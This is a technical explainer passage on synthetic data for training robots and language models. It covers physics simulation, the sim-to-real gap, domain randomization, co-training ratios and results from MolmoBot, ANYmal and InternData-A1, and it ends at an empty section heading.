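# Synthetic data in robot learning and in language models

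## What counts as synthetic data for a robot and for a language model?

Synthetic data is training or test data that a program or a model produces, rather than data recorded from people or the physical world. For a robot, it might be a picture of a kitchen from a graphics program. For a language model, it might be a coding exercise that an earlier model wrote. Developers in both fields use synthetic data because recorded data runs short or costs too much, but language-model developers already had the text of the web when they began using it, while roboticists had no comparable stock of recorded data.

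### How the two kinds of model learn

In machine learning, a language model and a robot controller are both called policies, meaning trained models that map what they observe to their next action. A language model observes the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A robot policy observes camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and its action is a motor command.

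A language model's training starts with pretraining on existing text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that a developer feeds the model the first part of a chunk of text and has it predict what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. Cutting the same chunk in different places yields many examples, and nobody has to label them. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could translate and answer trivia questions without training for either task. But it was still a raw text predictor, and OpenAI took two more years to turn that kind of model into ChatGPT.

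The later work is called post-training, and it uses two methods. In imitation learning, the developer collects demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task done well, and trains the policy to reproduce the actions in them. For a language model, a demonstration might be a question with a good answer that a person wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each attempt, or rollout, runs from the start of the task to its outcome.

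Robot policies now use most of this too. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a language model that also takes images and has been trained further to output robot actions. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first. Given a camera image and an instruction, it output a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which encoded a target position and angle for the robot's gripper and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

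The demonstrations behind RT-2 came from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs the movements and the camera images. Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers perform tasks with them more than 130,000 times over 17 months, Lee reports. A test with a can of Coca-Cola and some framed photographs showed what the web data contributed. The robot moved the can to Taylor Swift when told to, although Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data.

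Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ contains the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state at time $t$, and $A_t$ is a short sequence of future actions. Imitation learning raises the probability that $\pi$ assigns to the human operator's actions. The same description fits a language model if tokens replace motor commands. Training for most VLAs ends with imitation, usually with a final round of demonstrations on the particular robot. Some developers add a newer stage, RL on the robot's own attempts.

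RL also needs an environment: a starting situation, the permitted actions, the response to each action and a way to score the result. The usual notation for robots, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, set out, has a state $s_t$, a transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the next state after each action, a sensor model that turns states into observations, and a reward function $\mathcal{R}$. The policy acts on a summary of what it has observed and done so far. If $r_t$ is the reward that $\mathcal{R}$ gives at step $t$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this expected total as large as possible:

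$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a robot in a kitchen, $\mathcal{T}$ is physics, while for a language model working on a program, it is what the computer does when it runs the model's command. In the programming case, $\mathcal{R}$ can simply be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

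### Where the information comes from

Synthetic data is data that nobody recorded, but the label doesn't specify where the information in it came from. Knowing the source is more useful, because errors in the source become errors in the data. The example tasks here are a robot arm putting a mug in a sink and a language model fixing a bug that makes an online shop's program charge some customers twice.

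Some synthetic data gets its information from rules that people wrote. For the mug, the rules are in a physics simulator, which computes motion, contact and camera images from hand-written equations and 3D models. Someone supplies the mug's shape, its weight and the friction of its glaze. A script given the mug's exact position can then move a simulated arm through the task, and the developer gets thousands of demonstrations by shifting the mug, the sink and the lighting. For the bug, a short script can take a working shop program, delete the line that marks an order as paid, and store the broken version with the original as the correct repair. The broken program runs on an ordinary computer exactly as it would for a customer, whereas the simulated mug follows equations that only approximate a real one. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a perfect simulator is out of reach because friction,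 sensor delay and similar effects are too complex to reproduce in full.

A model trained on earlier data can also generate synthetic data. A language model can write a faulty payment function, an explanation of the fault and a corrected version without running any code. The robot counterpart is a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what a camera will record after a given action. It can produce a video of an arm lowering a mug into a sink that never existed. NVIDIA used a related method for its humanoid model GR00T N1, whose training set, according to Kadam and Parsa, included 300,000 "neural trajectories" from a video generator and 780,000 simulated ones. In both fields the information comes from the generator's training data, so its mistakes tend to look plausible. For example, a mug may pass through the faucet, or a corrected function may call another function that doesn't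 exist.

When a model generates data through its own attempts, the environment adds new information. If a robot arm reaches for a mug and the handle slips, the log contains a fact about that grip that no demonstrator supplied. A language model gets similar information when it edits a payment function, runs the tests and reads an error message. Attempts on a real robot are a borderline case of synthetic data because the camera images are genuine recordings, but they are included here because the policy, rather than a person, chose the actions. Failures are harder to recover from on a robot. A failed bug fix uses some computing time, and restoring the files undoes the damage. A failed grasp ties up an arm, and somebody has to put the mug back or sweep it up.

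Robots and language models need environments in which to attempt tasks, and developers now produce these in bulk. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *迈向具身智能的GPT时刻！Einsia AI开源首个万级具身RL环境RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), describes how projects such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith turn real code repositories, along with changes programmers proposed to them, into environments where a language model can run its repairs. Einsia AI has released a robot counterpart with on the order of ten thousand environments.

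An attempt's score can come from a checker, a program that decides exactly whether the attempt succeeded. One may exist for the shop program, such as a test that places one order and counts the charges. There is usually no checker for the mug in a real kitchen, or for much of what people ask of language models, such as making a repair easy to read. Developers then train a reward model, a network that scores attempts. It might estimate from the last camera image that there is a 90% chance the mug is in the sink. That estimate is a synthetic label. The policy trains on it just as it would on a person's verdict, and the information in it comes from the examples the reward model learned from. Robot training already uses a related method, RECAP, which Kadam and Parsa describe. It trains a network to estimate how much better than expected each action turned out, and the policy learns from those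 estimates.

Training sets often mix these sources, sometimes within a single example. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated Self-Play* (2026) reports that the robot company Skild AI had its model S1 practice soccer for more than 140 simulated years. The model generated the attempts, and hand-written physics code determined their results.

Data that developers describe as real is often partly synthetic too. The movements happened, but a model may have written the text that describes them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, trained the VLA LingBot-VLA 2.0 on real robot movements, but a vision-language model divided the recordings into steps and wrote the instruction for each. For human videos that came without motion data, software estimated the position of the hands from the images. Xiaomi (2026) also used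 a vision-language model to describe the clips in its pretraining set, which was too large to label by hand.

### The starting stock

Potter cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. The people who wrote this text weren't trying to train a model, but a language model can learn from it directly because the words are the actions it has to produce. Video of someone washing up is harder to use for training a robot, because it shows the mug moving but doesn't include the motor commands that would make a robot arm do the same.

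Somebody has to record robot actions on purpose. Teleoperation produces data that fits the robot closely because it comes from that same machine. But every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, the operator often cannot feel the object, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours from 20 types of robot and kept 50,000, after discarding jerky movements, episodes in which the robot hardly moved, and videos that did not match the logged joint positions.

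The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from Goldberg (2025), *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley and a co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics. Goldberg estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken robots and operators almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of ChatGPT's size would take 100,000 years. Goldberg restated the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to 1 later in 2025, in the MIT talk *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*.

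The language side of the ratio is easy to check roughly. Someone who reads 250 words a minute nonstop gets through about 130 million words a year, so ten trillion words take some 76,000 years. The other assumptions are shakier. The comparison assumes that an hour of reading and an hour of robot motion are equally useful for training a model, and that a general-purpose robot needs as many hours of data as a language model had. The projection also assumes a fixed pace of data collection. The robot side of the ratio counts only video paired with a robot's motor commands, which leaves out simulation and the 35,000 years of video on YouTube. It also leaves out the 22 years of real operation logged by Ambi's sorting machines, which Goldberg mentions in the same editorial, though all of that data comes from a narrow range of warehouse work.

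Since then the datasets have grown quickly, mostly because developers began accepting data collected without a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on over 100,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers. The American company Generalist announced in April 2026 that it had trained its model GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of data from devices worn by people. NVIDIA holds a million hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking and has released a tenth of it to the public, according to O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The startup Dyna Robotics also reports a million hours of first-person video, according to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. The table compares these datasets with Goldberg's 100,000 years, or 876 million hours.

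| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Years, nonstop | Goldberg's figure is larger by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | Robots | about 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 times | Kadam and Parsa |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Robots | 50,000 | 5.7 | 17,500 times | Wu and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | People with handheld grippers | over 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 times | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| GEN-1 | People with wearable devices | over 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 times | Generalist |
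| NVIDIA Human-1M | People, first-person video with tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 times | O’Shei |
| DYNA-2 | People, first-person video | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 times | topicqueue |

The assumption of a fixed pace was the first to fail. In November 2025 Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gave the company's total as 270,000 hours. Five months later the total was over 500,000, so the company had added about 26 years of recordings. At that rate it would need about 1,600 years to reach Goldberg's figure. That is still impractical, but it is far less than 100,000 years, and what the remaining gap implies for robots is disputed.

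How much the lower rows of the table should count depends on how well human movement carries over to a robot. O'Shei points out that video of hands lacks the joint torques, sense of touch and motor limits of any particular gripper. Generalist's results suggest that a good deal carries over anyway. After pretraining without robot data, GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data per task to reach an average success rate of 99% on a chosen set of tasks. Models without pretraining averaged 19%. Dyna's scores also improved with more human video, but slowly. Its score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million, with some robot training added each time.

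Almost nothing in the table is synthetic, apart from labels and estimated hand positions. Generalist's August 2026 model had no simulation data in pretraining, according to *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Other models train on a mix of simulated and real data. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports more than 8 million simulated trajectories, but they make up only 3.7% of the model's training data.

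That share is small even though simulated data is plentiful. Skild's 140 simulated years of soccer exceed every row of the table, and a developer with more computers can generate more. Goldberg accepts simulated data for robots that fly or walk but distrusts it for robots that handle objects, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

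## When does a robot trained in a physics simulator work in the real world?

The early results fit Goldberg's division between walking and handling objects. By 2020, a policy trained only in a simulator could walk a real four-legged robot through mud and snow, while robot arms with similar training missed most of the objects they reached for. Simulated training has since begun to work for picking up and placing rigid objects too. When a policy works in the real world with no real-world training data for that task, roboticists call it zero-shot transfer. Whether a policy transfers this way depends on what the simulator gets wrong and how much those errors matter for the task.

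### One step of a simulation

A physics simulator advances time in steps of a few thousandths of a second. Suppose a simulated arm is holding the mug. The policy outputs target angles for the joints, and a motor model turns them into torques. The simulator combines the torques with gravity and contact forces, then works out how everything moves. For a single body with mass $m$, position $x_t$, velocity $v_t$ and total force $F_t$, one of the simplest rules is

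$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \frac{F_t}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}\,\Delta t$$

This calculation is larger for an arm because its joints exert forces on one another. Shorter steps $\Delta t$ generally make the result more accurate but require more computation.

Contact is the difficult part of $F_t$. The simulator checks whether any bodies touch, usually with simplified shapes, so the mug may become a handful of blocks. Where a finger meets the mug, the simulator computes a force $N$ that keeps the two apart and a friction force $f$ along the surface. Friction has a limit:

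$$|f| \le \mu N$$

The friction coefficient $\mu$ depends on the two materials. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.4 in the simulator, two fingers that each press with 5 newtons can hold up to 4 newtons, so the mug stays put. If the real mug is wet and $\mu$ is 0.25, the same grip can hold only 2.5 newtons, so the mug slips.

Finally, the simulator renders the scene, drawing what the robot's camera would record. Fast renderers use an idealized camera, and slower ones trace the paths of light. The policy receives the image and the joint positions and outputs the next action.

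### Where the errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in results for one policy. If $J(\pi)$ is again the expected total reward, the performance gap is

$$G(\pi) = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|$$

A crude simulator can still be useful if this number is small. But reinforcement learning can make it larger, because training reinforces any movement that scores well, including those that work only because of a mistake in the simulator. For example, a simulated gripper might hold the mug by a corner that exists only in the simplified shape.

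Some simulator errors affect perception. Rendered images often lack lens flare, color fringes and the distortion a real camera produces when it moves. Simulated sensor noise is usually plain random noise, whereas real noise changes with temperature, motion and the surface in view.

Simulating contact adds further errors. Most simulators treat all bodies as rigid, but fingertips squash and robot arms flex. Friction also varies with sliding speed, and nobody can measure it for every object a robot might handle.

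Actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, also differ between simulation and reality. A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded torque at once. In a real actuator, the gears have some slack, the manufacturer's software filters the commands, and the electronics add a delay. Heavy load on the battery lowers the maximum torque.

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a simulator's motor model matters for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with springs in its 12 joints. The team used RL to train walking policies in simulators that differed only in the motor model. One simulator had ideal motors, and another had a hand-built model that the team had tuned for more than a week. With either policy, the real robot fell before completing a single step.

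The team succeeded with a small neural network that predicted each joint's torque from its recent movements. To train it, they moved the robot's legs in waves for less than four minutes and recorded over a million samples. On movements from the trained walking policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-meters, compared with 5.74 for the ideal motor model. The policy trained with this network walked for five minutes without a fall while people steered it with a joystick and pushed it. Another policy raised ANYmal's speed record by 25%, to 1.5 meters per second.

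### Measuring, randomizing and teaching

The motor network is a form of system identification, in which developers measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match. They record the commands sent to a real robot and the states $s_t^{\text{real}}$ that follow, then replay the same commands in the simulator. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's adjustable numbers, such as masses, friction and delays, they look for the $\xi$ that makes this error small:

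$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

Sometimes no value of $\xi$ fits well, such as when the equations treat a soft object as rigid. Developers can then train a network to correct the simulator's output. Measurement works best for the robot itself, because the policy always runs on that robot. It is much less practical for unfamiliar objects, such as the mugs in a kitchen.

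For quantities they can't measure, developers use domain randomization. They choose a distribution $p(\xi)$ and draw new simulator settings from it, usually at the start of each attempt. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result over all these simulators:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, J_{\xi}(\pi) \,\right]$$

Domain randomization varies the simulation during training, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision network on simulated images with deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters. Hwangbo's team randomized the robot's body instead. They trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with masses varied by up to 15% and centers of mass by up to 2 centimeters, because estimates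 from the design files could be off by about 20%.

Too wide a range makes the policy overcautious. Suppose $\mu$ for the mug can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.6 and the policy can't detect the value. A grip that always holds needs 5.9 newtons per finger, although 2.5 would hold the least slippery mug. If the developer extends the range down to 0.1, the safe grip rises to nearly 15 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledge that randomization can compromise performance, so developers usually measure what they can and randomize the rest. Aljalbout and colleagues describe another approach, which starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy succeeds.

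A policy can be less cautious if it can work out the conditions it is in. For example, a foot that slides farther than expected is evidence of slippery ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, built on this idea with teacher-student training. They split the problem in two because RL on the robot's ordinary sensor readings alone had failed to produce a walking policy in reasonable time.

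Training began with a teacher policy that receives information no real robot could have. The simulator supplies the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces and the friction coefficient. With this information, RL soon produces a good policy. The teacher compresses the information into a short list of numbers $\bar{l}_t$ and outputs an action $\bar{a}_t$.

The student receives only a history of the robot's own movements and has to reproduce both outputs. Its own versions are $l_t$ and $a_t$, and training reduces the loss

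$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \bar{a}_t - a_t \right\|^2 + \left\| \bar{l}_t - l_t \right\|^2$$

Matching $\bar{l}_t$ pushes the student to infer the terrain from how its legs have been moving. During this training the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher computes the right action for every state the student reaches, so the student gets corrections in the situations its mistakes lead to. The team also kept adjusting the simulated terrain, favoring ground that the current policy could cross 50% to 90% of the time.

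All of that ground was rigid, but the student also controlled real ANYmal robots as they walked over moss, mud, snow and loose rubble, without a camera or further training. The simulator therefore didn't need to model mud accurately, at least for a robot that could feel its footing and adjust. A robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimeters while carrying 10 kilograms, nearly a quarter of its weight, though training had never included such a load. In an underground robotics competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the student controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

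### Why handling objects took longer

The best-known early attempt at grasping went much worse. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to pick objects out of a tray, using images from a camera above the robot's shoulder. The policy succeeded on 99% of grasps in simulation and 21% on real robots with objects it had not encountered. Domain randomization of the images raised the success rate on real robots to between 33% and 37%. The mildest randomization scored highest and the heaviest lowest, though the differences were small.

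The team then added a network that redraws images. They trained it on pairs of pictures of the same simulated scene, one with random textures and lighting and one in a fixed, plain style, to turn the random version into the plain one. It then redrew real photographs in the plain style too, so the grasping policy got images much like those from its training. Success on real objects rose to 70%. Because the simulated contact physics was the same as before, most of the earlier loss in performance must have come from the images. Some gap remained, since the same learning algorithm reached 87% after training on 580,000 real grasps.

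The ANYmal policies avoided the image problem by using no camera. The hardware that mattered most was the robot's own, which the team could measure once. The robot mainly touched the ground, and it could often correct a poor foothold on the next step. Lee's policy also only had to make progress in the commanded direction, which is an easy goal. A gripper, by contrast, has to judge the shape and position of an unfamiliar object from pictures, and one bad contact can knock the object out of reach. James and colleagues identify the objects themselves as a difficulty separate from the differences in images and physics.

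### A test with no real robot data

The strongest evidence that simulation alone can now teach a robot to handle objects comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *MolmoB0T* (March 2026) describes MolmoBot, a VLA trained without any real robot data. Ai2 generated 1.7 million demonstrations, totaling 5,704 hours, in about 94,000 simulated environments, varying the lighting, textures, friction, camera positions and the robot's starting pose.

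A script generated the movements, using the exact position of each object and a list of precomputed grasps. It discarded any grasp that would hit something or that the arm couldn't reach, then moved the arm through fixed phases such as approach, grasp, lift and place. If the object fell, the script tried again, up to three times, which gave the policy examples of recovering from a mistake. The simulator also checked each attempt, much as a test suite checks a program. When the task was to put an object into a container, for example, at least half of the object's weight had to rest on the container. Only successful attempts went into the training set.

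MolmoBot's data cost $2 to $5 per hour of robot experience at cloud prices. That is cheap compared with a robot and an operator, but each graphics processor produced a little less than one hour of robot data per hour of computing. The simulator for the camera-free ANYmal had run about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer. MolmoBot's data required camera images, motion planning and a new scene for each episode, and many attempts failed and were thrown away.

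MolmoBot did depend on real data of another kind, because it started from Molmo2, a vision-language model whose training included large numbers of images and videos. The developers froze the part that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to the look of the simulator. MolmoBot's ability to recognize a real banana therefore came from ordinary pictures, and it learned how to move from simulated data.

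The real-world test used a Franka robot arm in four rooms at two institutions. In each room, each policy made three attempts at each of ten tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, for a total of 120 trials per policy. The main baselines were π0 and π0.5, VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. Both had been trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and then on DROID, a set of real demonstrations with the same kind of arm. The developers also trained MolmoBot-Pi0, which has the same architecture as π0 but learned only from the simulated demonstrations.

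| Policy | Robot training data | Workroom (of 30) | Kitchen (of 30) | Bedroom (of 30) | Office (of 30) | All trials (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 27 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 95 (79.2%) |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 18 | 16 | 7 | 15 | 56 (46.7%) |
| π0.5 | Real | 8 | 19 | 3 | 17 | 47 (39.2%) |
| π0 | Real | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 (9.2%) |

MolmoBot succeeded twice as often as π0.5, and *MolmoB0T* attributes the lead to the training data. The comparison with π0 supports this, since changing the data while keeping the same architecture raised the number of successes from 11 to 56. The quantity of data can't be the reason, because the simulated demonstrations for the Franka arm totaled only about 4,800 hours.

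The case is weaker against π0.5, the rival in the headline result. MolmoBot-Pi0 beat it by nine trials, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 39 trials of MolmoBot's lead came from a different model, which used a newer vision-language model and also received an earlier camera frame. The data may account for more than nine trials of the lead, since π0.5 has a better design than π0. A cleaner test would be to train π0.5 on the simulated data and run it on the real arm. The developers trained it that way but reported results only in simulation.

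The baselines had also trained on a wider range of tasks. DROID alone covers 86 tasks, and π0 and π0.5 had trained on much more than DROID. The simulated Franka data covers little besides picking up and placing, which is what the test measured, so a model trained on it should have some advantage.

Camera placement also affects the results. Most DROID recordings come from cameras near the robot's left or right shoulder, whereas MolmoBot trained with cameras all around the workspace. In the kitchen, where the test camera was in a DROID-like position, π0.5 succeeded 19 times, against 21 for MolmoBot and 16 for MolmoBot-Pi0. The kitchen also had its own objects and tasks, so camera position may not explain all of the change in results. Robustness to camera position is a benefit of simulated data, but the advantage over π0.5 will probably be smaller than the headline result for anyone who can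 put the camera in a DROID-like position.

Opening doors was harder. The developers trained a specialist policy for a wheeled robot with two arms and tried it three times on each of three real doors. The robot grasped the handle in 4 of the 9 trials and opened the door in 2. Hardware faults occurred in 5 trials, including both successful ones, so the results are weak evidence of how good the policy is. Some failures were unrelated to these faults. The robot had trouble with handles on the right side of the door, which were rare in its training data.

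Even the good result covers a limited range of tasks. The data includes rigid objects and objects with hinges or sliding parts, but not cloth or tasks that depend on delicate contact. *MolmoB0T* acknowledges that reliable use may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

### Which simulation choices matter

MolmoBot's developers varied many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested such choices separately in more than 10,000 real trials. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real data, then ran it on a real two-armed robot. The five tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. The table gives the average real-world success rate across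 the five tasks.

| What the simulator varied between attempts | Average real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background and table textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry helped more than varying the appearance. If the table and camera never move, a policy can do well by reaching for roughly the same place every time. When the table height changes, the policy has to use the camera image to work out how far to reach. This result makes it more plausible that the camera explains part of MolmoBot's lead.

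How often the simulator changes the scene also matters. Moving the camera at every time step, rather than once per attempt, raised average success from 20.8% to 26.7%. Changing the background at every time step raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%, while the effect for lighting was under one percentage point.

*MolmoB0T* includes a smaller experiment that seems to conflict with this. Spreading a fixed total of 50,000 demonstrations over more environments hardly improved real-world picking. But all of those demonstrations already varied the camera and the arm's starting pose, so extra rooms mostly added new scenery. Increasing the number of demonstrations did help. Each version had only about 30 real trials, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from extra rooms.

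Jin and colleagues also compared how much realistic images and realistic physics matter. Better rendering improved real-world success, though going beyond a medium setting added little. Setting gravity, friction and bounciness to extreme values did less harm than poor rendering. That is surprising if tiny contact errors are the main obstacle, as Goldberg argues. However, these policies learned by copying demonstrations, so they did not have to discover a grip through simulated contact. Most of the tasks also tolerate small errors, so the finding may not extend to tasks like threading a cable or carrying a full glass.

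RL without randomization produced most of the improvement seen when all five factors were varied. This test used a version of the model that outputs actions as tokens, as a language model does. After imitation alone, it averaged 5.6% on the real robot. Adding RL in a simulator raised the average to 33.4% without randomization and 42.8% with it.

The same policy averaged 70.8% in simulated scenes with unfamiliar conditions, so its performance still dropped considerably in the real world. The size of the drop depended on the task. Stacking bowls fell only from 68% to 64.6%, while hitting a block with a hammer fell from 72% to 16.2%.

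## How much real robot data can simulated demonstrations replace?

A policy trained only in simulation usually does worse on a real robot, so developers often add some real demonstrations, though the simulated share can still be very large. In tests on real robots, replacing one real demonstration took about one simulated demonstration on simple tasks and about eight on harder ones. Simulated data also replaced all the real robot data in one model's pretraining. Both findings come from tasks that simulators can model reasonably well, and they depend on how closely the simulated cameras and controls match the real ones.

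### Choosing the mixture

Co-training means training one policy on simulated and real demonstrations mixed in a chosen ratio. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, write the loss that training reduces as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Each term on the right is the imitation loss on one dataset, the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$ over its pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$. The co-training ratio $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the simulated data. In practice, the training program draws each example from the simulated set with probability $\alpha$ and from the real set otherwise.

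In one of the team's tasks, a humanoid robot had to move a cup from a plate to the table, and its policy was trained on 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all demonstrations are equally long, the policy trains on each real demonstration 50 times as often as on each simulated one, so it may memorize the real ones. Success was highest, at 95%, when $\alpha$ was 0.99, which made each real demonstration count about half as much as a simulated one. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.995 and 0.999 cut success to as little as 60%, presumably because the policy rarely trained on real images.

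No formula predicts the best ratio of simulated to real data, so developers train policies at several ratios and test each one, much as language-model developers test different mixes of web text, books and code. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares ratios for a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The ratio mattered most with only 10 real demonstrations, and adding simulated data made it matter less. At the best ratio, training on both kinds of data raised the number of successes in 20 trials from 2 to 14 with 10 real demonstrations, and from 10 to 19 with 50. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data.

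Maddukuri and colleagues report similar gains on six tasks, three for a Franka arm with 50 real demonstrations each and three for the humanoid with 20 each. Some of their simulated scenes resembled the test scenes, with the same kinds of objects but no exact copies, while others came from more general simulations not designed for the test tasks. Average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 76.8% with the general simulations, 81.1% with the matched scenes and 83.2% with both. One task, closing a cabinet door, inflates the average gain because its success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Without it, average success rises from 52% with real data alone to 80% with both kinds of simulation. Goldberg, whose editorial expresses doubts about simulated data for handling objects, is a co-author.

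### Replacing the pretraining data

Those policies learned a single task or a few related ones. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulation could replace the far larger and more varied robot data used to train a general VLA. The dataset, which has the same name, contains 630,000 simulated trajectories, or recorded episodes, totaling 7,433 hours. It covers 70 tasks, four types of robot and 227 indoor scenes, with rigid and hinged objects, cloth and liquids.

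The team generated the episodes much as MolmoBot's developers did, with scripted movements in varied scenes, and kept only the successes. Users define a task by chaining skills such as pick, place and push, so the same scripts can serve many tasks, including long ones. To save computing time, the program renders images only after an episode succeeds.

The team pretrained a model with π0's architecture on this data alone, starting from an ordinary vision-language model. They compared it with the official π0, which had learned from real robot recordings. Before testing, they fine-tuned both models on real demonstrations of each of the nine real-world tasks, so the simulated data replaced real robot data only in pretraining.

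On 49 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the model with simulated pretraining averaged 60.0% success in tidy scenes and 26.5% in cluttered ones. The official π0 averaged 55.0% and 20.0%, and the same architecture without robot pretraining averaged 23.5% and 2.5%. On five everyday real-world tasks, such as sorting trash and heating a sandwich, the model with simulated pretraining led by 6.2 percentage points. With 30 trials per task, that lead could easily be due to chance. The robots in those five tasks also appear in InternData-A1, which may have helped.

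The remaining four real tasks were a better test. They were folding clothes, sorting industrial parts, unscrewing bottle caps and zipping a bag, on a robot that appeared in neither pretraining set. The two models performed about equally. The evidence supports the claim that simulated pretraining matched real pretraining, but not that it was better.

A comparison with three public datasets shows that the simulated tests alone would have been a poor guide. Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World consist of real recordings, while RoboCasa is simulated. Tian and colleagues pretrained the same architecture on each.

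| Pretraining data | Type | Simulated tasks, tidy | Simulated tasks, cluttered | Real: sorting trash | Real: passing a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Real | 32.5% | 11.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| AgiBot World | Real | 52.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| RoboCasa | Simulated | 50.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| InternData-A1 | Simulated | 60.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

RoboCasa nearly equaled AgiBot World in simulation but averaged 18% on the two real tasks, against AgiBot World's 55%. Tian and colleagues attribute InternData-A1's advantage over RoboCasa to more realistic images and more data. How closely the simulated robot matches the real one probably matters too. Maddukuri and colleagues got good results from RoboCasa data using the same model of arm as in the simulation, whereas Tian and colleagues tested on two-armed robots. Maddukuri and colleagues also re-rendered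 the episodes from cameras placed roughly like the real ones.

Variety also helped. When the team left out InternData-A1's pick-and-place episodes, 31% of the total, success in tidy simulated scenes fell only from 58% to 57%. When they instead left out the tasks that combine three or more skills, 22% of the total, it fell to 54%. A dataset of only pick-and-place episodes, however large, is likely to be a weaker base for other tasks.

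### How many simulated demonstrations equal a real one?

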